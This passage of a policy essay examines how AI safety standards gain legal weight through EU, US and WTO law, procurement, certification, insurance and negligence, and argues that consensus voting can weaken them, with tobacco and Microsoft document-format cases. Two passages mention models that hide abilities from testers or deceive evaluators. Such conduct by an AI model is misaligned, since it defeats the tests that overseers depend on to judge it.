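The EU chose the fixed dates. The main high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified as high-risk under Article 6(2) and Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems classified as high-risk under Article 6(1) and Annex I, which lists product laws such as those on toys and medical devices. The EU adopted the amending regulation with these dates on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

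Its recitals give the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The Commission estimated that the change would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. There is no proof that any company held up a standard to get this result, but a company that wants more time now knows that a slow committee can help delay the law by 16 months.

Fixed dates make this harder to repeat, because the rules will now apply whether or not the standards are ready. Parliament and the member states would have to pass another act to delay the rules again. This is an improvement on the Commission's proposal, under which late standards would have postponed the rules automatically, up to a backstop date.

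Some effects of the delay will last well beyond 2027. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new units of the same model. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

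The remaining standards may be late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) aimed to have them available by the fourth quarter of 2026. But in July 2026, Danish Standards reported that the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still out for consultation. Consultation on the bias and data quality drafts was not expected to start until September. Those twelve weeks would end in late November at the earliest, leaving little time to respond to comments before the end of the year.

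### References to standards in US law

American law gives AI standards a weaker and less consistent role. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and describe how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires much the same description.

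Neither law names a standard or presumes that a company following one is safe. A developer could satisfy this item by describing a very modest use of standards. However, SB 53 also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer commits to a particular ISO standard in its framework and then doesn't follow it, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A voluntary standard thus becomes binding, but only for a developer that chose to include it. The reference to industry best practices also covers documents that no standards body has approved, so a framework could include a rule from SAFA, the companies' planned standards body, alongside an ISO standard.

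Some states offer companies more in return for following a standard. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company from liability if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 as a benchmark for the risk policies of companies that use high-risk systems. Both laws mainly concern how people use AI, such as in decisions about jobs, rather than how developers test frontier models.

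The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own. An agency can depart from this if using such standards would be unlawful or impractical, but it must explain why. Under Circular A-119, the government's guidance on the law, the organisations that write these standards should be open and balanced, follow due process, hear appeals and work by consensus. ISO and IEC could reasonably claim to meet these criteria, but SAFA, which three competitors are planning and would fund, might not.

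This policy does not make any standard compulsory. An agency needs legal power to regulate something before it can require a standard, and Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. If Congress did, an agency could incorporate a standard into its rules by reference. Such a reference covers only one edition, so a rule can keep requiring an old text after the committee has improved it. This form of lock-in would be a serious problem for tests of AI models, which become outdated quickly.

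### The WTO rule on international standards

International standards also limit what governments may require. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers compulsory product rules, and its Article 2.4 requires countries to use a relevant international standard as a basis for those rules if one exists or is nearly finished. A rule that follows the standard for a legitimate purpose, such as safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

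A weak standard from SC 42 could therefore put pressure on a country that wants a strict rule. Peru used Article 2.4 in this way to challenge an EU rule that allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines". An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a description, such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru.

But Article 2.4 contains an exception for standards that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a country's purpose, and the agreement recognises that countries may choose their own level of protection. The EU could argue that this exception covers ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission has already found unsuitable for the AI Act. In the sardines case, the Appellate Body put the burden on Peru to show that the food standard was effective and appropriate. A country challenging a strict AI rule would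 probably have to show the same about the weak standard.

The rule may not apply to frontier models, because it covers goods and most customers use these models over the internet, which looks more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services covers standards in much less detail. Enforcement is also uncertain. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing government can often block a final ruling by appealing. Trade officials can probably use the rule more effectively to object to a draft law than to overturn it.

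### Procurement and certification

A customer can require a standard much faster than a legislature can. If a bank or a ministry will buy only from suppliers that follow ISO/IEC 42001, a company that wants the contract has little choice but to follow it. Large technology companies can pass the requirement down to their own suppliers. Microsoft, for example, has asked some suppliers of AI systems for sensitive uses for ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

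When public buyers in the EU refer to a standard in a tender, they must normally add the words "or equivalent", and they cannot reject a bidder that proves it meets the requirement in another way. This protects small firms that cannot afford a certificate. It also lets a company offer a stricter method than the standard, but the buyer does not have to reward the company for it.

Certification gives customers something simple to ask for. An independent certification body, usually supervised by a national accreditation organisation, audits the company and issues the certificate. ISO itself does not certify anyone. A certificate generally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The company pays the auditor and chooses which of its services the certificate covers.

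Amazon Web Services announced its certification to ISO/IEC 42001 in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. A company can therefore benefit from a standard it had no known role in writing. Microsoft, whose employee edited the standard, has also had some of its AI services certified.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so certification shows that a company has processes for managing AI and that an auditor found them in use. It does not show that a model passed any safety test. A customer who understands this may still want the certificate, because relying on it is cheaper than inspecting the supplier. But a purchasing department might mistake it for proof of safety and stop asking questions.

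### Insurance and negligence

Insurers have reason to ask about standards because they need some way to judge the risk of covering AI. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, produced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A company whose insurer adopts these clauses has to find separate cover for that harm. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, wrote its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combines audits against it with insurance.

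Insurers have a reason to prefer demanding standards because they pay for losses, and they can refuse cover or raise the price without waiting for a committee to agree. But they have few past claims from which to learn which requirements reduce losses, and they limit how much they will pay. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it is a poor judge of how much to spend on preventing the worst disasters.

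If someone sues a developer for negligence in the United States, the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care. Following an industry standard is evidence that it did, but not a complete defence. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and most tug owners did not provide radios. The court still held the owner responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

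Courts can even hold a standards body liable for its standards. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the association, which had not recommended a test that might have kept HIV-infected blood out of the supply. Other American courts have often refused to hold standards bodies liable, so this one case poses little risk to SC 42. It would be more relevant to an American body such as SAFA.

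The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, the court presumes that it was defective. The directive gives a company no equivalent presumption in its favour just for following a voluntary standard.

### An example: a developer that meets a weak standard

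Suppose SC 42 publishes a standard on testing models for dangerous capabilities. The standard requires a developer to choose its own tests, record the results and have a manager sign them. One developer gives its model a multiple-choice biology quiz, files the score and releases the model. A competitor also pays outside experts to test whether its model can break into computer networks. Both developers meet the standard. Some months later, criminals use the first developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers.

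| Route | What the first developer gains | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| EU law today | A document to show the AI Office | It has no presumption, and the Code requires an assessment of cyberattack risk |
| EU law, if the text became a cited harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | The AI Office can try to prove a breach |
| California and New York | An easy entry in its safety framework | It must keep the promises in the framework |
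| US federal policy | A text that an agency would have to consider before writing its own | An agency can explain why the text is impractical |
| WTO rules | An argument its government can use against stricter countries | Those countries can call the standard ineffective |
| Procurement | A pass in tenders that ask only for this standard | Buyers can ask for more |
| Certification | A certificate, if auditors offer one | The certificate covers only the standard's own requirements |
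| Insurance | Possibly cover, or a lower price | The insurer can exclude cyberattacks |
| Negligence | Evidence of reasonable care | The hospital can point to the competitor's tests |

Citation in the Official Journal would make the most difference. Today the AI Office could ask why the developer never tested its model for hacking, and the developer would have to justify the omission. If the Commission had cited the weak standard as covering the duty to test models, the AI Office would have to prove that the developer had broken the law despite following the standard, and the developer could cite the Commission's approval in its defence.

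The competitor would benefit very little from its extra tests on most of these routes. It would have the same presumption, the same entry in its framework and the same certificate as the first developer, but higher costs. The tests would help mainly with a careful insurer, a demanding customer or a jury, and a jury would hear about them only after someone had been hurt.

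## Why consensus may produce weak safety requirements

A company can gain a good deal from a weak standard, particularly once the Commission has cited it. Whether committees are likely to write weak standards is a separate question, which critics often answer by counting who sits on the committees. But the need for consensus could also weaken standards, even if every expert declared an employer and acted in good faith.

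### The argument

1. Participants in a standards committee differ in how strict a rule they will accept.
2. Those who want a laxer rule can block a stricter one, or at least delay it.
3. Companies that would bear the cost of a strict rule have the most reason to take part, so they attend more than the people whom the rule would protect.
4. The committee therefore settles on a text close to what its more reluctant members will accept.
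5. Laws, contracts and audits then refer to that text, which makes it hard to replace.

If all five hold, safety requirements start low and stay there.

Corporate Europe Observatory accuses large technology companies of using standards committees to get "lightweight and difficult-to-enforce rules". Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, makes the milder claim that, without outside pressure, companies have weaker incentives to agree on robust standards for limiting harm to others than on standards that make products work together. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, by the economists Farrell and Simcoe (2009), offers a general reason why firms with a stake in a particular outcome tend to be over-represented. Taking part costs money, while everyone shares the benefits of a good standard.

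By contrast, *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, says that consensus among stakeholders is meant to produce results that reflect "the best available technical solutions".

Cost is only one reason countries disagree about what a standard should require. Their laws also differ, so they can disagree about a bias threshold even if no company has lobbied them. For example, American regulators use a rule of thumb that a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a system following this rule would be illegal in the UK.

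### A vote among forty countries

Suppose forty countries vote on a draft whose strictness is measured by a single number. The first country accepts a strictness of up to 1, the second up to 2, and so on up to 40. No country rejects a draft for being too lax. In ISO and IEC, a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are negative, which here means eleven or more. The strictest draft that can pass is therefore 11, which only the first ten countries oppose. At 12, the eleventh country also votes against the draft, and it fails.

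| Rule or situation | Strictest draft that passes |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 |
| More than a quarter against defeats a draft, and four countries with limits above 11 reject anything above zero | 7 |
| More than a quarter against defeats a draft, and countries 21 to 30 abstain | 8 |
| More than a quarter against defeats a draft | 11 |
| CEN's thresholds, if all the countries have equal populations | 15 |
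| Simple majority | 20 |

ISO and IEC's consensus rules do not require unanimity, which would let the most reluctant country decide the result alone. It takes 11 reluctant countries to stop a draft, so the vote does not lower every standard to the weakest level any country wants. But 11 is still well short of the 20 needed to block a draft under a simple majority.

A few votes can change the result substantially. If a company persuades four of the countries with limits above 11 to reject anything above zero, any such draft starts with four votes against it. It then fails if more than six other countries oppose it, so the strictest draft that passes falls from 11 to 7. The company would have to persuade four mirror committees, which is hard but much easier than persuading eleven. Countries may also vote together. AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies, describes a complaint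 by US standards interests that European countries increasingly vote as a bloc in ISO and IEC. If the complaint is right, whoever persuades the bloc gets many votes at once.

Abstentions can also weaken a standard. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that members from the Global South often abstain because they participate less in the work. If countries 21 to 30 abstain, only 30 votes count and eight negative votes are enough to defeat a draft, so the limit falls to 8. If the ten most reluctant countries abstained instead, the limit would rise.

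Voting against lax drafts is a weak way for strict countries to get a stricter standard. Suppose the four strictest countries reject any draft below 20. ISO and IEC count their negative votes together with those of countries that find the draft too strict, so the strictest draft that can pass is still 7. A larger group can raise the result. If eleven countries reject any draft below 11, only a draft of exactly 11 can pass. If they reject any draft below 12, no draft can pass.

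Real drafts have many clauses, so a country might accept strict testing in return for loose reporting duties. The resulting standard could be stricter or weaker than predicted from any one number.

### Why drafting can end lower than the vote

The vote only sets an upper limit on strictness. A draft of strictness 3 would also pass, with two countries against. Countries that would have accepted 11 may then have to choose between 3 and no standard. The result therefore depends heavily on how strict the draft is when it leaves the working group, which doesn't vote.

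Suppose the most reluctant expert in the group will accept safety requirements up to a strictness of 3, the next up to 6, and everyone else up to at least 11. The convenor has to decide whether an objector is important enough to hold up the text, and an expert from a leading AI company may well be. If the convenor wants a text that nobody keeps opposing, the draft will have a strictness of 3. If the convenor overrules the first expert but not the second, it will have a strictness of 6.

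*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) finds a strong norm in ISO and IEC of trying to accommodate every technical objection from a national body. It also notes that a committee cannot return to an earlier stage and reopen issues it settled there unless a later vote rejects the draft outright. An early concession made to satisfy one expert can therefore survive long after people have forgotten the reason for it. Roberts and Ziosi also heard that newcomers often reopened subjects a group had nearly settled, which gives a patient objector more chances to press a point.

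An objector also needs a technical reason. According to Büthe and Mattli, committees can overrule objections that lack one, and have done so. This should restrain companies, since the cost of a test is not a technical reason. But they can still object that a test gives unreliable results, which is a technical reason and is true of many tests of AI models. A charity may find it harder to give a technical reason. If it thinks that a hiring tool should never be allowed to disadvantage disabled applicants by more than a certain amount, it is making a moral claim, which the committee can rule out as non-technical.

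### Who takes part, and who can afford to wait

Büthe and Mattli have the best evidence on who takes part, although it is old and does not cover AI. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed standards managers and experts at firms in five industries, including chemicals and medical devices, in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK. They received 1,385 responses, a 32% response rate. Early involvement was rated important or very important for influencing a specification by 73% of American firms and 79% of European ones. Firms were more likely to get involved if the first proposal differed from their current practice, and if switching to it would cost them more. These findings support the third step of the argument fairly directly, though the survey covered product standards in general, not safety rules in particular.

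Other results fit less well with the idea that the biggest companies get what they want. After Büthe and Mattli controlled for other factors, a firm's size had no effect on how often it took part. Some of those factors, such as having employees with committee experience, are probably correlated with size, so this doesn't show that small firms can take part as easily as large ones. American firms also did worse than European ones, despite their larger home market. The first drafts of international standards differed from American firms' practice more often than from European firms' practice. By the public enquiry, 83% of European firms typically knew about a coming standard that affected them, compared with fewer than 70% of American firms.

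In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli explain such differences by how well each country's institutions fit the international ones. Companies do best if their national body tells them early about upcoming standards work and then presents a single position. Their article *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises the research behind the book, which covered more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews. The research found that governments played little part in these negotiations. For AI, this means that an American company may gain more from its German subsidiary's seat on DIN's committee than from the US government's support.

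Standards work also takes time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

Farrell and Simcoe model what happens when experts wait for each other to give in. Two companies each propose a design, and each knows only how good its own is. Both would rather have either design than no standard. If a design of quality *q* wins, its owner earns *W* × *q* and the other company earns *L* × *q*, where *W* is larger than *L*. The companies cannot compromise or pay each other to concede (in reality, such payments might break antitrust law), so the contest ends only when one gives up.

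Farrell and Simcoe measure the companies' vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, where *W* is the value of winning and *L* is the value of losing. They find that the better design wins because its company holds out longer, but the delay grows in proportion to *v*. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. By the time a company with a design of quality 0.5 concedes, delay has destroyed a share 1 − 0.75^*v* of the standard's value. This share is 25% if winning is worth twice as much as losing, and 58% if it is worth four times as much.

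This favourable picture of consensus, as slow but picking the better proposal, depends on two assumptions that suit phone chargers better than safety tests. The first is that everybody prefers some standard to none. A company that would have to pay for the tests may well prefer none, in which case it loses nothing by waiting, and ISO and IEC will cancel the project if it runs too late. The second is that the most patient side has the better proposal. Farrell and Simcoe themselves point out that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so waiting may favour the large firms' proposals. A charity whose grant ends soon is even less able to wait than a small firm.

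In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) tested whether conflicting interests cause delay. The study covers the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards by "rough consensus". Its working groups received 3,521 drafts between 1993 and 2003, and Simcoe analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of email domains on each group's mailing list that belonged to private-sector organisations, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

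Commercial groups might be slow for other reasons, such as working on harder problems, so Simcoe compared standards with a control group of other documents that the same working groups publish through the same process. Companies have little reason to argue over the other documents because the organisation does not endorse them. As the commercial share rose, standards took longer but the other documents did not. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to a standard relative to the control group. The commercial share grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of roughly eight months for a typical standard. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the effect fell to 5.4 days per point.

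Simcoe measured delay and did not test whether the resulting standards were weak. In the study's theory, conflict can even improve a standard, because participants hold out for something better, though Simcoe warns that efforts to satisfy everyone could cancel out the improvement. These results are good evidence for the second step of the argument, but they do not show that the fourth follows from it.

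They also concern a body with no government waiting for the result. JTC 21 is under more pressure. *European standardization in flux*, a 2026 study by Hennessy and Mügge that draws partly on ten interviews, finds that the Commission has interfered in AI standards to an exceptional degree, including by joining working group discussions on fundamental rights. The Commission can also threaten to write the rules itself. A company that expects the Commission's version to be stricter has a reason to settle, because holding out no longer prevents a rule. Hennessy and Mügge warn that such interference could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standards more broadly.

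### Five ways to weaken a text

Experts usually argue about wording and rarely about a single number. Several kinds of wording can make a clause easier to accept without openly lowering the requirement. The clauses below are invented examples of what a standard on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities might contain.

| Change | Strict clause | Clause that is easier to agree on |
|---|---|---|
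| Vague wording | Outside experts spend at least 200 hours trying to defeat the safeguards | The developer tests the safeguards appropriately |
| A process in place of a performance level | The model helps with at most 1 in 1,000 harmful requests | The developer sets a target and records the result |
| Optional annex | The main text requires six named tests | An annex lists the six tests for information |
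| Narrow scope | The rules cover every model that the developer uses or sells | The rules cover only models on sale |
| Omission | The developer checks whether the model hides abilities from testers | The committee leaves the subject to a later edition |

Vague wording is probably the most tempting way to reach consensus, because it lets people who disagree vote for the same sentence. In the example of forty countries, a lax country can read "appropriately" as 3 and a strict one can read it as 15, and both vote yes. An auditor or a court then has to settle the disagreement. Precise rules are possible where people know what to measure. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the Commission's own specification for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV, which sets out how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should run them,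 what to record and which thresholds a test must pass.

Process requirements can be reasonable, because developers build very different systems and a threshold that makes sense for a chatbot may be meaningless for a medical scanner. But a company can meet a process requirement with a poor result, as long as it documents the result. Some standards combine process and performance requirements. IEC 61508, on the safety of electronic systems, assigns one of four levels according to the risk of a failure, and each level has its own required measures and performance. A consensus body wrote it, so consensus can produce firm requirements. Pouget and Zuhdi contrast it with an IEEE standard on transparency, which has five measurable levels but gives little guidance on which level a given risk calls for, so a company could pick the lowest.

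Standards committees have long settled disagreements by making parts of a standard optional. Farrell and Simcoe note that many compatibility standards include vendor-specific options, which let each company keep part of its own design. Customers notice and complain if two products then fail to connect, but they see no difference when a developer skips an optional safety test.

Narrow scope and omission are the hardest to spot, because a reader has to think of what is missing.

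### Why a weak text can last

A weak first edition would matter less if the committee soon improved it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes international standards as encoding best practices developed over decades. Frontier AI is too new to have decades of practice behind it, so a first edition is more likely to need correcting. Yet under ISO's new rules, a first edition that the committee confirms once could stay unchanged for 17 years. Revising a standard takes much more work than confirming it, because revision requires experts and a new agreement among the same people who settled for the old one.

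A company can also keep using the old edition of a European standard until the Commission cites the stricter one. If it has designed its compliance work around the old edition, it will argue for a long transition.

Once a standard is published, auditors build checklists from its clauses and train their staff on them. A company with a three-year certificate will not welcome a harder audit. Auditors have mixed interests, since a new edition makes their checklists obsolete but also gives them something new to sell.

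Committees can still correct a standard quickly when the fault is obvious. *The Politics of International Standardization* (Bjørkholt, 2025) recounts how ISO agreed on a standard for the corner fittings of shipping containers in 1965. The standard defined what the fittings looked like but not the loads they had to withstand. A little over a year later, the committee approved a new standard that specified the loads. Owners had to weld new fittings onto thousands of containers, which cost millions of dollars.

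This is a counterexample to the fifth step, since a later edition was stricter and came quickly. It also shows why waiting is expensive, because every container built to the old design added to the cost of the change. Software is easier to change than steel, so AI developers may face lower costs. But the container revision had two advantages that a committee revising a test for dangerous capabilities may lack: engineers could calculate the loads on a corner fitting, and nobody gained from containers that broke.

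In the voting example, only one of the eleven opposing countries has to change its mind to raise support from 11 countries to 12, but nine have to for support to reach 20. A serious accident might persuade that many, or tests might become so cheap that companies stop objecting to them.

### Companies that want stricter rules

The argument assumes that the companies involved want weaker requirements. Some may want stricter ones, because a strict rule can hurt their competitors. A developer that already pays for extensive tests would lose little if everyone had to run them, while a smaller rival might have to leave the market. Suppose the four most reluctant countries in the example now accept anything up to 20 because their largest companies would benefit. The strictest draft that passes then rises from 11 to 15.

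A rule can be strict without making anyone safer. Büthe and Mattli give the example of a 1986 Japanese standard for skis. Japan's young ski industry asked for the standard, and the committee kept foreign manufacturers out of its meetings. No foreign manufacturer's skis met the design requirements. Officially, the standard was needed because Japanese snow was different, which would make imported skis unsafe. Japan withdrew it after the American and European governments complained under international trade rules, but by then the season's sales were nearly over.

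Consensus in an international committee makes that kind of abuse harder, because the foreign manufacturers could have objected. But it also makes useful strict rules harder to adopt. Smaller developers can object if they suspect that a large rival wants expensive tests to shut them out, and they may not be able to tell an honest proposal from a cynical one. A large company's support for strict rules weakens the argument only if the rules address a real risk and the company can persuade the developers who would find them harder to meet.

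### Whether a modest floor still helps

A standard with weak requirements may still improve on the practices of the most careless companies. Cihon's 2019 report, as Finadium's *FHI* summarises it, credits international standards bodies with spreading cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries and with safety standards that the nuclear industry uses. The report also notes that firms have incurred significant costs to meet environmental standards, so voluntary rules can be expensive to follow.

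How much a minimum standard helps depends on how the developers that already exceed it respond. Suppose five developers make safety efforts of 2, 4, 9, 14 and 18, an average of 9.4. If they all follow a standard set at 7, the first two rise to 7 and the average rises to 11. But if courts, customers and regulators all treat the standard as sufficient, and the other three developers cut their efforts to match it, the average falls to 7. That is lower than before the standard, even though the worst developer has improved from 2 to 7.

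How much a minimum safety standard helps depends on which companies create the risk. For biased hiring tools, the main problem is probably careless companies, and a standard that made them much more careful would do a lot of good. For the risks of the most capable models, the companies to worry about are the few that can build them. If those companies already do more than the standard requires, it won't improve safety and may give them a reason to do less.

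### Weak interests or missing knowledge

Pouget and Zuhdi offer a technical explanation for vague AI standards, one that doesn't depend on companies' interests. Engineers can check ordinary software piece by piece, but for most machine learning systems they have to rely on testing, which is weak evidence of how a system will behave in new situations. On this account, committees set requirements for processes and transparency instead because nobody knows how to write the technical ones.

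Some of the caution about strict requirements also comes from groups that might be expected to favor them. Pouget and Zuhdi report that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority. The consumer group ANEC and the digital rights network EDRi took a similar view and wanted such decisions to stay within the democratic process. A standard may therefore lack a threshold for discrimination because civil society groups asked for it to be left out.

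As the Commission argues, companies could supply part of the missing knowledge, but some of the companies that know most about frontier AI, such as OpenAI, are largely absent from the committees. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that this is because these companies have no tradition of standards work and little incentive to learn it. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should keep to well-established problems and leave cutting-edge tests to faster institutions. If the standards bodies do this, formal standards will lag behind best practice even when everyone involved wants them to be good.

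A committee that cannot measure a danger can still write a strong standard by advising people to avoid it. Part of IEC 61508, for example, recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems at all, because its functions are difficult to verify. But AI companies seem unlikely to agree to such advice in a standard about their own products.

Safety requirements may be weak because committees don't know how to measure safety, or because weak requirements serve companies' interests. If ignorance is the cause, requirements should be weak mainly where nobody has a good measure, and they should become firmer as measurement improves. If companies' interests are the cause, requirements should also be weak where measurement is easy but compliance costs money. For example, a committee may not know how to test whether a model is deceiving its evaluators, but ignorance would not explain a failure to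 specify how long a developer must keep its test records.

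## Three earlier cases of company influence on standards

The ISO test for cigarettes understates what smokers inhale, and manufacturers were already arguing about the problem at ISO meetings in 1985, so ignorance does not explain it. This case shows what can happen when one industry dominates a committee. Microsoft's campaign for its document format met far more opposition and won on the second ballot. Financial firms that wanted a weaker version of an internet encryption protocol failed at one standards body and then got much of what they wanted from another.

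### Cigarettes and smoking machines

*Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* describes ISO's standard method, in which a machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. Unlike the machine, smokers cover some of these holes with their lips or fingers and may take bigger or more frequent puffs to make up for weak smoke. The machine can rank brands under identical conditions, which is what US regulators wanted when they adopted a similar test in 1967, but a low reading does not mean that a smoker inhales little.

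The ISO committee on tobacco, set up in 1968, relied on CORESTA, a research association made up mostly of tobacco companies. CORESTA developed and tested the methods, and the committee turned them into standards. Internal documents that the companies had to release after US lawsuits describe this arrangement. In 1993, a Philip Morris employee estimated that about 80% of the ISO committee came from industry, and advised colleagues to do the technical work within CORESTA "and then have it endorsed by ISO". Only seven of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 plenary said they represented their national standards body. In 1996, when government laboratories wanted a say in a method for roll-your-own cigarettes, CORESTA planned to settle the method first and then invite them to help validate it.

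Competitors did challenge each other. British American Tobacco sold a cigarette called Barclay as having 1 milligram of tar. Its filter let in air through four channels, which a smoker's lips partly blocked, and the cigarette delivered 5 milligrams when the channels were blocked. Philip Morris, whose rival alone had this advantage, complained that the standard test was unsuitable for such a filter. In 1989, after four years of argument at ISO, the companies agreed that CORESTA would develop a new test for it, without changing the readings for conventional cigarettes. Neither company had a reason to challenge the ordinary filter holes, which lowered the readings for both.

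The choice of test method also affected whether a cigarette was legal. A 1990 European directive limited tar to 15 milligrams. According to a 1993 memo by a Philip Morris executive, the company had expected the limit in 1988 and formed a team from 23 markets to harmonise the national tests. The resulting ISO method lowered readings by about 1 milligram. Marlboro's reading fell from about 15.5 milligrams to about 14.5, and the executive noted that the product had not changed.

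In *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, Baker (2014) rejects the claim that the industry changed the method to suit itself, and says critics rely on "a few highly selective quotations" from company memos. Harmonising national tests is a normal job for ISO, and an executive may exaggerate a project's success. But the Marlboro figures are specific, and the problem with the filter holes doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

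### How EU law came to depend on the cigarette test

The EU's current tobacco directive (2014) sets maximum levels of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide and names the ISO standards laboratories must use to measure them. In 2018, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking and 14 other organisations asked the Dutch product safety authority to withdraw cigarettes that exceeded the limits in normal use. They wanted a stricter test, Canadian Intense. Tobacco Reporter's *Ruling Could Impact EU Smoke Measurement* (2022) reports that a Dutch public health institute had found emissions above the limits when the filter holes were covered.

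The authority refused, and a Rotterdam court sent questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld the directive in February 2022 (*Filter cigarettes*, 2022). The Court held that the directive allows no other method and that the industry's part in writing the standards did not make the directive invalid. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests, but the Court found that this does not rule out all industry participation. It also refused to judge the directive by studies published after the directive was adopted in April 2014. Later evidence that a test is misleading may therefore not help persuade a court to strike down the law that requires the test.

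The campaigners did win one point. The ISO standards bound manufacturers but not the general public, because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal. The Rotterdam court then ruled that the foundation did not have to accept the ISO method, which took too little account of the blocked holes. The authority and the Dutch health ministry appealed, alongside Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco companies (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

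The Court of Justice of the European Union sided with them on the method on 21 April 2026. In *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), it held that people must have free access to standards that EU health law relies on, and that the EU must bear the cost. But because the foundation already had access to these standards, it could not insist on another method, and so lost its means of challenging the test. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment, noting that it did not affect their copyright protection.

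ISO published a more demanding test in 2018. The machine takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds, just over three times the older test's volume per minute, with all the filter holes blocked. EU law still requires the older test. The Dutch campaign site TabakNee, in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*, puts emissions in actual use at two to three times the official readings and says that only the European Commission can now change the method.

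### Microsoft's document format

Microsoft Office had its own file format, Office Open XML, while a rival, the Open Document Format, was already an ISO standard. InternetNews' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* (2008) notes that ISO approval was likely to help Microsoft win public-sector contracts. Microsoft took its format to the industry association Ecma, which submitted it to JTC 1 through the fast track in December 2006, so the text was already finished when countries first voted on it.

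The five-month ballot closed on 2 September 2007, and the draft failed both tests for approval, according to ISO's announcement, preserved in Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007). Only 53% of the votes from JTC 1's participating members were in favour, short of the required two-thirds. Of all votes cast, 26% were against, just over the limit of a quarter.

Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) described the same ballot as a success, with 51 countries in favour, or 74% of the votes. Both accounts are accurate. JTC 1 had 41 participating members, so at most 22 of the 51 supporters can have been among them, and the other 29 or more did not take a full part in the committee. If three more non-participating countries had voted yes, the negative share would have fallen to a quarter and the draft would have met that condition, but winning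 over the participating members was harder.

This made membership valuable. Several countries became participating members of JTC 1 shortly before the ballot, and some national committees also grew quickly. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just in time to vote for the format. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for doing so, and called it a mistake. The Swedish Standards Institute annulled the vote, officially because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. A Swedish yes would not have saved the draft, but the episode showed that a company could change a country's position with little effort when the national committee was small and easy to join.

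The failed ballot did not end the project. Countries had submitted 3,500 comments, which covered just over 1,000 separate issues after the organisers removed duplicates. In February 2008, delegates had five days in Geneva to settle them. At eight hours a day, that is less than two and a half minutes per issue. They discussed the issues countries considered most important, such as accessibility and date formats, and settled the rest by vote.

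Countries then had 30 days to change their votes. This time 75% of the participating members' votes were in favour, and the share of all votes against had fallen to 14%. ISO (2008) attributed the result to the revisions. Some countries probably switched because the text had improved, but ISO's figures cannot show how many did so and how many responded to lobbying by Microsoft or its partners.

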